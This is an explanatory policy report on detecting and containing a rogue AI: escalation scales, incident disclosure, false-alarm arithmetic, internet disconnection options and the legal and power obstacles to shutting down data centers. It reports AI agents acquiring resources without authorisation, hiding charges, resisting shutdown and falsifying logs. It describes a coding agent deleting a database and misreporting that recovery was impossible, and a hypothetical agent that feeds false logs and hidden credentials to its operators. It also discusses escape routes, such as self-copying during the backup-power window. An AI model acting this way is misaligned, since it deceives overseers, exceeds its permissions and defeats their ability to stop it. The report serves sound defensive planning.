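| 3: High | A consistent pattern across different uses, or two indicators in the same system | Agents at several companies do this, and some hide the charges |
| 4: Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm | Agents at many companies rent servers, hide the charges and resist shutdown, and customers lose money |
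| 5: Emergency | Control measures fail and harm occurs at scale | Copies keep running after companies close every account they can find, and essential services fail |

In August, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (IST, 2026) rated that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI as Level 2 because the agents had reached real systems and the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorized resource acquisition. But IST also found deception and manipulation in the worst AISI case, in which an agent used fake identities to promote malicious code. That makes three indicators in a single case, which is one of the criteria for Level 4. The scale doesn't make clear whether meeting one criterion is enough.

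*An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an interview with the framework's authors, gives a simpler test. At Level 3 people can still reverse the situation, while at Level 4 they may be losing that ability. By this test the AISI case was well below Level 4, because the project's maintainer rejected the code and AISI could stop the agent. Reversibility is the more useful test for contingency planning, because counting indicators could rank an agent that lies but is easy to switch off above one that nobody can reach.

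The scale works best if loss of control develops gradually, as IST expects. If a capable system escaped on its first attempt, there might be no series of smaller incidents to raise the level beforehand. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control could happen in ways nobody has foreseen, and that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use. They leave detailed responses to later publications.

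### RAND's framework and who should tell whom

The July 2025 RAND report by Somani and colleagues focuses more on what people should do once they notice something. It identifies deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models. But the team found no consensus on which signs best predict a loss of control, and they recommend standardized tests to make detection more reliable. They also want governments to track computing resources and share more information with developers and others.

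One recommendation for reporting a suspected rogue AI is that developers decide in advance who will report what, and practice doing it. Governments should consider making such reports mandatory. Employees of AI companies should have their own channel for disclosures, with whistleblower protection, so that a warning can get out even if managers ignore it. Developers, government departments and national AI institutes should also coordinate with one another and across borders.

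Other proposals try to define the emergency threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes immediate international escalation if a model's weights leave its developer's possession or the developer loses control, even before anyone has confirmed harm. Its reasoning is that there may be little time to intervene and no single organization can see everything.

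Disclosure is currently much slower. The security company Manifold counted 59 publicly reported incidents of agents causing unintended harm, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. In the simple growth model with slow removal, a population of copies would grow about 33-fold in 70 days. Companies may warn victims privately before they tell the public, but TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent's breach. A 24-hour deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it would shorten only the delay after that point.

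### Why confirmation is hard

Evidence that an AI system carried out an attack doesn't show that it acted on its own. In a ransomware campaign that the security company Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, an AI agent diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). AND Magazine's *Part 2* reports that the FBI warned in November 2026 about hackers using an AI-driven program to automate intrusions. A state could use similar tools and then blame a runaway AI.

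The US agencies' definition doesn't help victims much with this problem. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. According to National Law Review, if an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in something it read, the agencies count its actions as instructed. That distinction helps a developer trying to fix the cause, but the break-in looks the same to a victim either way.

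Responders may find it easier to establish what the attacker depends on than whether it is a person or an AI. If the activity stops when a company suspends one account, the attacker probably needed that account. If it continues from several unrelated machines, responders have a more serious containment problem, whether or not a person is in charge. Neither result is conclusive, because the attacker, human or AI, could pause deliberately.

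An agent's own log can be misleading even when nobody has tampered with it. Early data from Sysdig's monitoring product suggest that the operating system runs about seven processes for every action an agent logs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also falsified some of their records, though AND Magazine, citing another outlet, reports that they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people.

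In the Replit incident of 2025, a coding agent deleted a customer's live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see rudimentary self-preservation in this. The false claim could also have been an ordinary mistake, but it delayed the recovery either way.

Investigators can check an agent's logs against a cloud company's bills or a victim's sign-in records. A system with administrator control of a victim's machine might alter the logs stored there, so the victim needs copies elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still working out how its logging guidance should change for AI incidents.

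### How often an alarm would be false

Because rogue AIs are rare, even an accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100,000 cloud accounts rent processors powerful enough to run a large model, and that a rogue AI is using 10 of them. A detector flags 99% of the rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These numbers are invented. The chance that a flagged account is really rogue follows from Bayes' rule:

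$$P(\text{rogue} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.01$$

Here $p$ is the share of accounts that are rogue, $s$ is the share of rogue accounts that the detector flags, and $f$ is the share of innocent accounts that it flags. The detector flags about 10 rogue accounts and 1,000 innocent ones, so a flagged account has only about a 1% chance of being rogue. If there were no rogue AI, the detector would still flag about 1,000 accounts, so officials could not tell from the number of flagged accounts whether one was loose.

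A second check with the same error rates would leave about 10 rogue accounts and 10 innocent ones, raising the chance that a flagged account is rogue to about 50%. A third would raise it to about 99%. This works only if the checks make mistakes independently. Three checks that rely on the same falsified log might be little better than one. Requiring every check to agree also lets more rogue accounts escape. If each check caught 80% of them instead of 99%, almost half would escape by passing at least one of the three.

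The amount of evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do with it. If a measure costs $C$ whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents damage $L$ if it is real, the measure is worth taking when the chance of a real alarm is greater than $C/L$. The amounts below are also invented.

| Measure | Cost | Damage prevented if the alarm is real | Chance needed | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
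| Watch the account closely | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% | One alarm |
| Suspend the account | $100,000 | $2 million | 5% | Two checks |
| Shut down a whole data center | $80 million | $100 million | 80% | Three checks |

Closer monitoring is worthwhile even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Shutting down a data center on the same evidence would usually disrupt thousands of customers needlessly. Warning other companies and governments also causes little disruption, so the threshold for sharing an alarm should be much lower than the threshold for acting on it. A plan that uses one threshold for both will lead to late warnings or needless shutdowns.

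If shutting down the data center would prevent far more damage, say $10 billion, the required chance falls to 0.8%, and a single alarm would be enough to justify a shutdown. But officials can also wait for another check, which would avoid about 99% of the mistaken shutdowns. Quick checks are very valuable because, in the growth model with slow removal, the number of copies would rise by about 0.2% in an hour but 42% in a week. The case for acting before a second check is strongest when a capable system has just escaped and has no backups yet.

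### What wider monitoring would cost

In the example, investigators would look into about 100 innocent customers for every rogue account they found. Some of those customers would be working with medical records or trade secrets. Companies might move their work to cloud providers that ask fewer questions, where a rogue AI might also find it easier to rent computers. A system built to find rogue AIs could also help governments watch journalists or political opponents.

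Developers have commercial reasons to say little about incidents, since a report can bring lawsuits and bad publicity and reveal how their systems work. IT Brew reports that only 12% of the incidents in Manifold's count were described with the exact model and version, and 24% with a full explanation of the cause. Confidential reports to a government agency would reduce some of these risks, but outside researchers would learn less.

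But noticing the system two weeks earlier would roughly halve the number of copies responders had to remove in the slow-removal case. Much of that benefit might be available without reading anyone's files. Cloud companies already need payment details and hardware records for billing, and could check them for suspicious combinations. They could also keep more detailed logs for a limited time and release them only after an alarm and with a court's approval.

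Developers should accept the closest monitoring, because they run the most capable models and the best-documented incidents of 2026 began on their machines. Monitoring private households would be much harder to justify, because it would intrude on the privacy of far more people and most home computers could not run a large model. Without it, though, a swarm of small models on consumer devices could spread for longer before anyone noticed.

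## Disconnecting part or all of the internet

Once officials believe a rogue AI is spreading, they can try to cut it off from machines it has not yet reached. They might disconnect one data center, a whole country or, in the extreme case, the entire internet. Disconnection would stop an agent that relies on a company's model. A copy that holds its own weights could no longer spread to new machines or work with other copies, but it would keep running until people found and removed it.

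### How traffic finds its way

The internet is a collection of independent networks that belong to phone companies, universities, cloud companies and other organizations, and no organization controls them all. Vermeer (2025) puts their number at about 200,000 in a RAND analysis, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

When a doctor in Nairobi opens the website of a laboratory in Frankfurt, her computer first uses the **domain name system (DNS)** to turn the site's name into a numerical address. At the top of this system are 13 root servers, which 12 organizations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. The root servers direct other servers to the directory for each ending, such as .com or .de, and that directory points to the server that holds the website's address. Servers along the way store the answers for a limited time, so most requests never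 reach a root server.

The doctor's request then has to cross several networks. Under a set of rules called the **Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)**, each network announces which blocks of addresses it can reach, and its neighbors pass this on. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbors look for another. Networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them, so one company's mistake can cause outages far away. A few large companies, called Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. They can reach the entire internet through agreements to exchange traffic with one another for free.

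A request sent over the internet also needs a physical path. Many networks connect at **exchange points**, buildings where they link their equipment. More than 1,000 exchange points have at least two connected networks. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, and more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025. Large companies also link their networks privately, and some own cables.

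### Three ways to shut down the whole internet

Vermeer considers a rogue AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at measures that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, including nuclear bursts in space and AI programs built to fight the rogue AI. He examines three methods of disconnecting part or all of the internet, which officials could combine. He ran no tests and calls the analysis preliminary.

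If the Tier 1 providers **withdrew all their routes** at nearly the same moment, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. For this to work, the US government would need control of nearly all these companies at once, and they would have to be able to act quickly. The rogue AI would also have to be unable to build fast routes through smaller networks. Vermeer thinks this last assumption may be unrealistic for a very capable system.

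It is also doubtful that the United States could control the companies. There is no published list of Tier 1 providers, and most are probably based outside the country. If only the American providers complied, they might isolate the United States while the rest of the internet kept working. Monitoring systems would also detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. A newer security system for BGP could put control in fewer hands, but it is not yet common. In a small survey in 2022, only 15% of respondents had reviewed or tested it.

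**Disabling the root servers** might be easier for the United States, since nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters there. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Officials would still have to shut down every copy of the servers worldwide, and answers already stored on other networks would delay the effect. Vermeer expects most name lookups to fail after about a day, though some network administrators could use their own copy of the root servers' file.

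More seriously, a rogue AI may not need domain names. It could save the numerical addresses of the machines it uses, but most people and businesses could not work that way. Defenders contained the Conficker worm by blocking domain names, but its author soon added a way for infected machines to communicate directly. If the AI can plan ahead, disabling the root servers would probably harm its opponents more than the AI itself.

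**Disconnecting exchange points** has a better chance of affecting the rogue AI, because it removes physical connections. A few exchange points, in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, handle a disproportionate share of traffic. A 2016 estimate, now a decade old, was that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic passed through one county in Virginia. Vermeer thinks that disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points, along with important groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic.

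Disconnecting the entire internet would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement among governments. Even then, private links, satellites and connections within countries would remain. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the entire internet fast enough to matter, and expects the attempt to slow traffic without stopping it.

Slowing traffic might not help much. The 119-gigabyte model from Air and colleagues' replication tests takes about 16 minutes to copy between data centers. If a shutdown cut the connection's speed by 99%, copying would take about 26 hours, which would still leave plenty of time for a copy that goes unnoticed for ten days. A model ten times larger would need about 11 days, so a slow network would hinder the largest models much more. Slower traffic would hardly affect the short messages that copies might use to coordinate.

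Withdrawing routes also works only if three of these assumptions are all true. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. These odds are invented, but the chance of success affects when officials should act. A measure that does damage $C$ and is certain to prevent damage $L$ is justified if the probability that the alarm is real exceeds $C/L$. If the measure works only with probability $e$, that threshold rises to $C/(eL)$. With $e$ at 12.5%, even officials who were certain the alarm was real would need to expect the rogue AI to do more than eight times as much damage as the shutdown. This calculation leaves out any benefit from partial success.

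Vermeer concludes that fast action by one country is unlikely to be enough, and that governments should plan coordinated local, regional and national responses before a crisis. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar view, but he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their agreement is not fully independent.

### Isolating one network or one country

Smaller disconnections need fewer people to cooperate, do less damage and are easier to reverse. They also leave more places for copies to survive.

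| What responders isolate | Who has to act | How a rogue AI might survive | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account or machine | A developer or cloud company | Other accounts that nobody knows about | One customer |
| One data center | Its operator and the companies that connect it | One connection that responders missed | All of its customers |
| One country | Its network operators, usually on government orders | Copies inside the country, or a connection the government still allows | Most people and businesses there |
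| The whole internet | Companies and governments in many countries | Private links, satellites and saved addresses | Nearly everyone |

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes voluntary from compelled disconnection. A developer or cloud company can cancel an agent's credentials and cut its connections without waiting for a government, but this fails if the agent has credentials that no human knows about. If companies can't or won't act, US officials would have to compel the network providers, exchange points and building operators that connect the system to the internet. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal powers for this unsuitable, untested or both.

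A single missed connection could defeat the effort. If a data center has eight independent connections and responders have a 95% chance of closing each one in time, they have only about a 66% chance of closing all eight. Officials could improve these odds by recording a site's connections in advance, including its private ones.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching off one system may not stop a process that already involves several systems and organizations. Disconnecting one site could still end the incident during the self-exfiltration window, before the system has backups.

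Regional isolation can also help later, if a rogue AI has not reached every region. Suppose the 10,000 suitable machines in the growth model with limited hardware are spread evenly across ten regions. If responders isolate all ten regions while copies exist in only two, the population settles at 1,000 instead of 5,000. The eight clean regions could then send people and equipment to the other two. But a single undetected copy, running or dormant, could start the spread again in a region thought to be clean.

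Gruetzemacher thinks partial disruption is useful even though copies of the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere. He also ranks the infrastructure that an AI system depends on by how much harm shutting it down would do, from data centers (the least) to networks to power (the most). On this ranking, officials who know which data centers a rogue AI is using should isolate those before disrupting a national network.

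### What governments have managed to do

National internet shutdowns are the best evidence of what a government can achieve when it controls the networks on its territory. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), based on traffic through the company's network, recorded four in the first quarter of 2026. The end date for Iran's second shutdown comes from later reports.

| Country | Occasion | Traffic | Length |
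|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | January presidential election | Effectively zero | About four days, with full service only after 13 days |
| Iran | Mass protests in January | Near zero | About 19 days, with two brief returns |
| Republic of the Congo | March presidential election | Near zero | About 60 hours |
| Iran | War from February 28 | Well under 1% of the previous level | About 87 days |

Governments can cut off public internet access quickly. Uganda's regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public access from 6 p.m., and traffic collapsed at about that time. At the country's main exchange point, domestic traffic fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1.

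Iran's national internet shutdown lasted 2,093 hours. Most of the country's routes remained visible to the rest of the world, which suggests that operators filtered traffic instead of withdrawing routes. Selected users could still reach approved websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026), senior officials had SIM cards with access to the global internet, and the government later extended it to some professions. Other Iranians could use only a slower, censored national network.

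This kind of filtering would appeal to emergency planners because it could keep hospitals and banks online while disconnecting most other users. But a rogue AI could potentially exploit every exception. Iran's authorities wanted to stop people from communicating, so a little leftover traffic did not matter much to them. An AI system that had taken over an approved account would still have had a connection. Copies could also have spread between machines in Iran over the national network.

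None of these governments needed a foreign company's consent to cut off its own population. A government trying to disconnect the whole internet would have to persuade operators abroad to cooperate, so a successful national shutdown is little evidence that a global one would work.

Restoring service can also take a long time. Shortly after Iran began reconnecting people in May, the monitoring company NetBlocks estimated that devices' ability to connect was at about 86% of its earlier level, but another company, Kentik, found that traffic was only about 40% of normal. Connections were still slow and heavily filtered, so a cutoff's effects can continue after officials announce its end.

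### Hospitals, payments and the people responding

The first day of Iran's January shutdown gives some idea of how quickly ordinary services fail. Esfandiari and Payande report in *The Sovereignty Paradox* that cash machines and card readers stopped working nationwide. One-time passwords no longer arrived, so people could not get into their bank accounts. Healthcare systems went offline, text messages nearly disappeared, and newsrooms published emergency phone numbers. For almost a week, even Iran's own messaging services could not deliver messages.

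Their account is a commentary and does not measure how many patients were harmed. Iran also has long experience of shutdowns. When the connection began to fail in early January, many Iranians hurried to back up passwords and download documents. People elsewhere would probably be less prepared.

Estimates of the economic cost of Iran's wartime shutdown differ widely. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the direct loss at $30 million to $40 million a day, and thought indirect losses were probably twice as large. Over 87 days, the direct loss would come to about $2.6 billion to $3.5 billion. Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* gives losses of more than $6 million a day, or about half a billion dollars in total. The war was also damaging the economy, which makes it hard to isolate the cost of the shutdown. Iran's communications minister said that about 10 million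 people had jobs that depended on the internet.

A richer country could lose much more in a much shorter time. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. This is more than either estimate of Iran's direct losses over 87 days, though the figures measure different things.

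The internet kept working throughout the CrowdStrike outage, so technicians could look up the repair instructions and contact one another, and most businesses could still take payments. Shutting down the whole internet would remove these advantages and affect far more organizations. It would also threaten industrial control systems, public safety services and traffic control, which Vermeer lists among the functions that depend on the internet.

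A shutdown would also cut off responders, who use the internet to compare evidence, distribute patches and collect logs from machines they cannot visit. German police removed the Emotet malware by sending out an update over the internet, which they could not have done with the network down. Vermeer notes that after a global shutdown, people would have to organize to eradicate the AI without the internet.

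Losing communications could cancel out much of the benefit of a shutdown. In the growth model with slow removal, suppose a shutdown halves the copying rate to 0.05 a day. If removal continued at 0.05, the population would stop growing. But if the loss of communications slowed removal to 0.02 a day, the population would still double about every 23 days, compared with 14 days without the shutdown. Before officials order a shutdown, response teams therefore need another way to communicate, such as radio or a separate network, and printed contact lists. They also need removal tools at each site, because they may not be able to download them later.

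Planners should also know in advance how long these services can manage without the internet. A hospital that can use paper records for two days gives officials time to isolate a region and search it, but it might not cope with a search lasting two months. The search could take that long because dormant copies of the AI may be much slower to find than running ones are to stop.

### Why a standing power could be abused

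Governments already shut down the internet for political purposes, and they are doing it more often. *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) reports that shutdowns in 2025 broke the previous year's record and that many authorities now treat them as a routine response to political tension. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) found that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year. York writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Rosson and Anthonio for Access Now, both of which campaign against shutdowns. Cloudflare's traffic measurements independently support the reports of recent shutdowns, but not the long-term trend.

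A law that let officials disconnect a country because of a rogue AI would give them another justification for shutdowns. Uganda's regulator said its shutdown was necessary to prevent misinformation and electoral fraud, although officials had denied days earlier that they were planning one. Iran described its wartime shutdown as a military necessity. The public would find a claim about a rogue AI even harder to check, because few people would have access to the evidence and some of it might be secret. Officials who kept their own connections, as senior Iranians did, would also have less reason to end the shutdown.

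Supporters of emergency powers can reply that a government willing to abuse a shutdown can usually order one already, so a careful law would mainly help governments that respect legal limits. But a law can also require network companies to install equipment that speeds up disconnection, and a later government could use it for other purposes. A centralized switch would also be an attractive target for a hostile AI system.

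The main proposals in the United States and Britain avoid some of this danger by covering AI systems and data centers instead of the public internet. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would require orders to be proportionate to the threat. Officials could first order a company to restrict access or disable one capability, and order a full shutdown of the model only if necessary. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, without giving the government direct access to its servers. Such an order could do serious economic damage, but it would not cut citizens off from one another.

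A proposed amendment to a British cybersecurity bill would give data center operators as much notice as possible of a shutdown order and let them challenge it in the High Court. It would also require regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government had not endorsed the amendment, and in September 2026 it rejected calls for an AI kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

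Safeguards also have to address mistakes made in good faith. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that officials could cause economic harm if they use a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards. He is concerned about companies losing access to an AI model, but the concern applies even more strongly to a whole country losing internet access.

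Some of these safeguards would also suit a power to disconnect networks. A law could define the emergency narrowly, require officials to try smaller disconnections first where time allows, and let a court review the order within a day or two after the disconnection. Advance notice is less suitable, because a rogue AI might learn of the order and prepare for it.

Limiting how long an order lasts would also be important. In Iran, an administrative court suspended a government decision to restore access, according to Finance.ua's *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки*. An order that expired after, say, 72 hours would require officials to justify each extension.

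A fixed time limit on a shutdown conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep measures in place until responders have verified that the threat is gone. It may be impossible to prove that no dormant copies remain, so a government that wanted to stay in control of the network could always claim to need more time. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would make that claim harder to sustain, but it could end a justified shutdown too early. Ending a shutdown early is less risky if officials can reconnect one region at a time and isolate it again when a copy reappears.

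## Shutting down data centers by software, court order or power cut

Disconnecting a rogue AI from the internet leaves it running on the machines it already has. Stopping it completely requires shutting down those machines or the software on them. In an October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state authorities in the US could lawfully cut an AI system's power fast enough, although many people assume this would work as a last resort. If companies won't act voluntarily, a court order is more realistic than a power cut.

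### Six steps from monitoring to a power cut

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | The developer or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and cancel credentials | The developer or cloud company | The system has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
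| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compel disconnection from the network | Network providers, exchange points, building operators | Officials miss a connection, or their legal powers don't fit |
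| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

The power cut comes last because it is the least precise and most disruptive measure. A developer can stop one model while everything else keeps running, but a utility would normally have to cut power to the whole building.

Some developers are trying to speed up the early steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face attack and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its agents, so automation could save time. But it would work only on machines and accounts that the company controls.

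Colgan and colleagues describe four ways the earlier steps could fail and leave officials considering a power cut. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, the developer might be unable to act, the system might have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. If each failure had an independent 10% chance of happening, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases. But a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, or by giving them false monitoring data, so planners can't assume the combination is that unlikely.

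### An agent on leased hardware

In the paper's example, an AI developer licenses a closed model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building where many companies keep their computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders.

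Monitoring fails because the agent sends the firm false logs that show nothing wrong. Canceling the agent's credentials fails because it has created more under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut down the model either, because the developer's license covers what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

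The data center operator could still switch off the firm's machines without affecting other customers, but it might be reluctant to because the firm is a paying customer with a contract and its own logs show nothing wrong. A court could order the operator to act, but a judge would first have to weigh the victims' evidence against those logs. To disconnect the machines from the network instead, officials would have to find every company that connects them. The electric utility might be one of the agent's victims. Even if it carried out an order to cut the power, other companies in the building would lose grid power too, and the backup generators would start.

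A better contract would have prevented some of this. The license could have required a way for the developer to stop the model, and the firm could have kept a second set of logs that the agent couldn't alter, both with existing technology.

Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. If a system threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. Those obstacles matter more when an agent is doing serious damage but courts and companies still expect everyone to follow normal procedures.

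### Finding the machines

The paper identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of locating the hardware, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing a rogue AI's internet address as one way to locate it. All three authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the paper's optimistic case, the AI has reached only a few data centers that are easy to find. In its pessimistic case, many copies are running on home computers or a botnet, and finding them all may be effectively impossible.

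An internet address usually leads investigators to a network company, which must then identify the customer who was using it. In the leased hardware example, a hospital might see connections that appear to come from another victim. Investigators would have to repeat the search at that victim, and perhaps at several more, before they reached the colocation data center.

Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites able to run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to train it. Training a leading model takes many thousands of processors working together for weeks or months. They need a very large building and a large grid connection, and the permits and construction are hard to hide. A single running copy needs only enough processors to hold the weights and answer requests. The largest model that copied itself in Air and colleagues' tests ran on two processors.

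A developer needs many large sites to serve millions of customers, but a rogue AI could do harm with a few copies. A server with eight data-center processors draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 0.01% of the load of a 100-megawatt data center, so the utility could not detect it from the building's electricity use.

Records of who bought the processors would narrow the search for data centers running the AI, but they would not show what each processor was running or who was renting it at the time.

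### Who can order the power off

The main obstacle to a fast power cut is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). US electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial facility in an emergency like this, and they don't account for the possibility that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order under existing law, but the AI might have copied itself elsewhere by then.

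Grid operators can't fill this gap on their own. In August 2026, PJM, the largest in the United States, proposed an emergency procedure for power shortages. Data centers would have to use less power from the grid or switch to their own generators before households lost power. But PJM said it currently had no authority to curtail power to those sites and would need cooperation, according to a Reuters report quoted on Slashdot.

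The federal government used emergency powers over data centers earlier that year. During a winter storm that left more than a million people without electricity, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM, the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centers to turn on their backup generators (Luke and Harrison 2026). Officials can evidently act quickly in an emergency that the law anticipates. But the data centers kept running on their generators, so this measure would not have stopped a rogue AI inside one.

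US authorities took over the Gameover Zeus botnet under court orders in 2014, but they had time to plan that operation. To prepare for a rogue AI, officials could draft the applications in advance and decide what evidence they would show a judge. They would still have to identify the right data center before they could name its operator in an application.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. For example, the US kill switch bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models at short notice, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. That requirement would not help with the agent on leased hardware unless it also covered licensed copies on other companies' machines. A US order would also have limited reach over an AI system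 running in several countries. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) notes that the infrastructure behind AI systems is spread across data centers around the world.

### Backup power

Engineers design data centers to keep working when the grid fails. Batteries take over immediately, and generators then supply the building for as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

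In the summer of 2024, voltage fluctuations in northern Virginia forced 60 data centers to switch abruptly to on-site power, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. In July 2026, a transmission line fault in Ashburn, in the same region, caused another mass switch to backup power. pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026) reports that the load on the grid fell almost instantly by more than 3 gigawatts. The equipment would respond in much the same way if a utility cut the data centers' power on purpose.

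The delay could give the system time to copy itself elsewhere. If a site has enough fuel for 48 hours, one machine with a one-gigabit connection could send out the 119-gigabyte model from the replication tests about 180 times in that period. A power cut alone would therefore warn the system and give it two days to respond. Officials should disconnect the network first, or at least at the same moment.

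Officials could also order the operator to turn off its generators. But an operator willing to do that could switch off the servers instead, which would be faster and would spare the other customers. A power cut is therefore most useful when the operator is unreachable, unwilling or compromised, but officials may then have to wait for the generators to run out of fuel or stop new deliveries. This helps explain why Colgan and colleagues call grid disconnection a weak backstop at best.

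Cutting grid power may become even less effective. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, finds that more companies are considering off-grid power for their data centers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Power First* that on-site generation is moving from emergency backup to permanent supply. A site that produces all its own electricity has no grid connection to cut, so officials would have to stop the generators or their fuel. A physical off switch that no software could bypass would help at these sites, but someone would have to install it before the emergency.

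Suddenly cutting power to data centers could also harm the grid. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, issued a "level three" warning about data centers. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that they are now large enough for an abrupt drop in their demand to set off cascading failures and widespread blackouts. Disconnecting one ordinary building should be manageable, but if officials wanted to cut off several of the largest sites at once, grid operators would need time to reduce the electricity supply to match.

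After the 2026 disturbance, Savalia (2026) wrote in *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that he expected mandatory "ride-through" rules soon, which would require data centers to stay connected through brief faults. The rules would make accidental drops in demand less common, but would not give officials a way to shut a data center down.

### When the system can move

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They acknowledge that some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if the agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. A rough version of the condition for success is

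$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{order}} + t_{\text{backup}} < t_{\text{move}}$$

A shutdown works only if finding the hardware, obtaining an order and exhausting the backup power take less time than the system needs to start running somewhere else, counted from the moment it has a reason to leave. If finding the hardware took one day, obtaining the order two and using up the backup fuel another two, the system would have to need more than five days to move. It would spend most of its time finding another suitable machine, since installing a copy took an hour or less in the replication tests.

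Secrecy would improve the odds of a successful shutdown. If the system didn't detect the search or the court proceedings, it would have no reason to rush to copy itself elsewhere before officials cut its network connection. But a cautious system might make a backup before anyone started looking for it.

The assumption fits the paper's own example poorly. If the agent has access to 300 organizations, and each has a 1% chance of owning hardware that could run it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The agent would be much easier to trap if its model needed an unusually large number of scarce processors, or if it had broken into its victims' email and payment systems but could not install software there.

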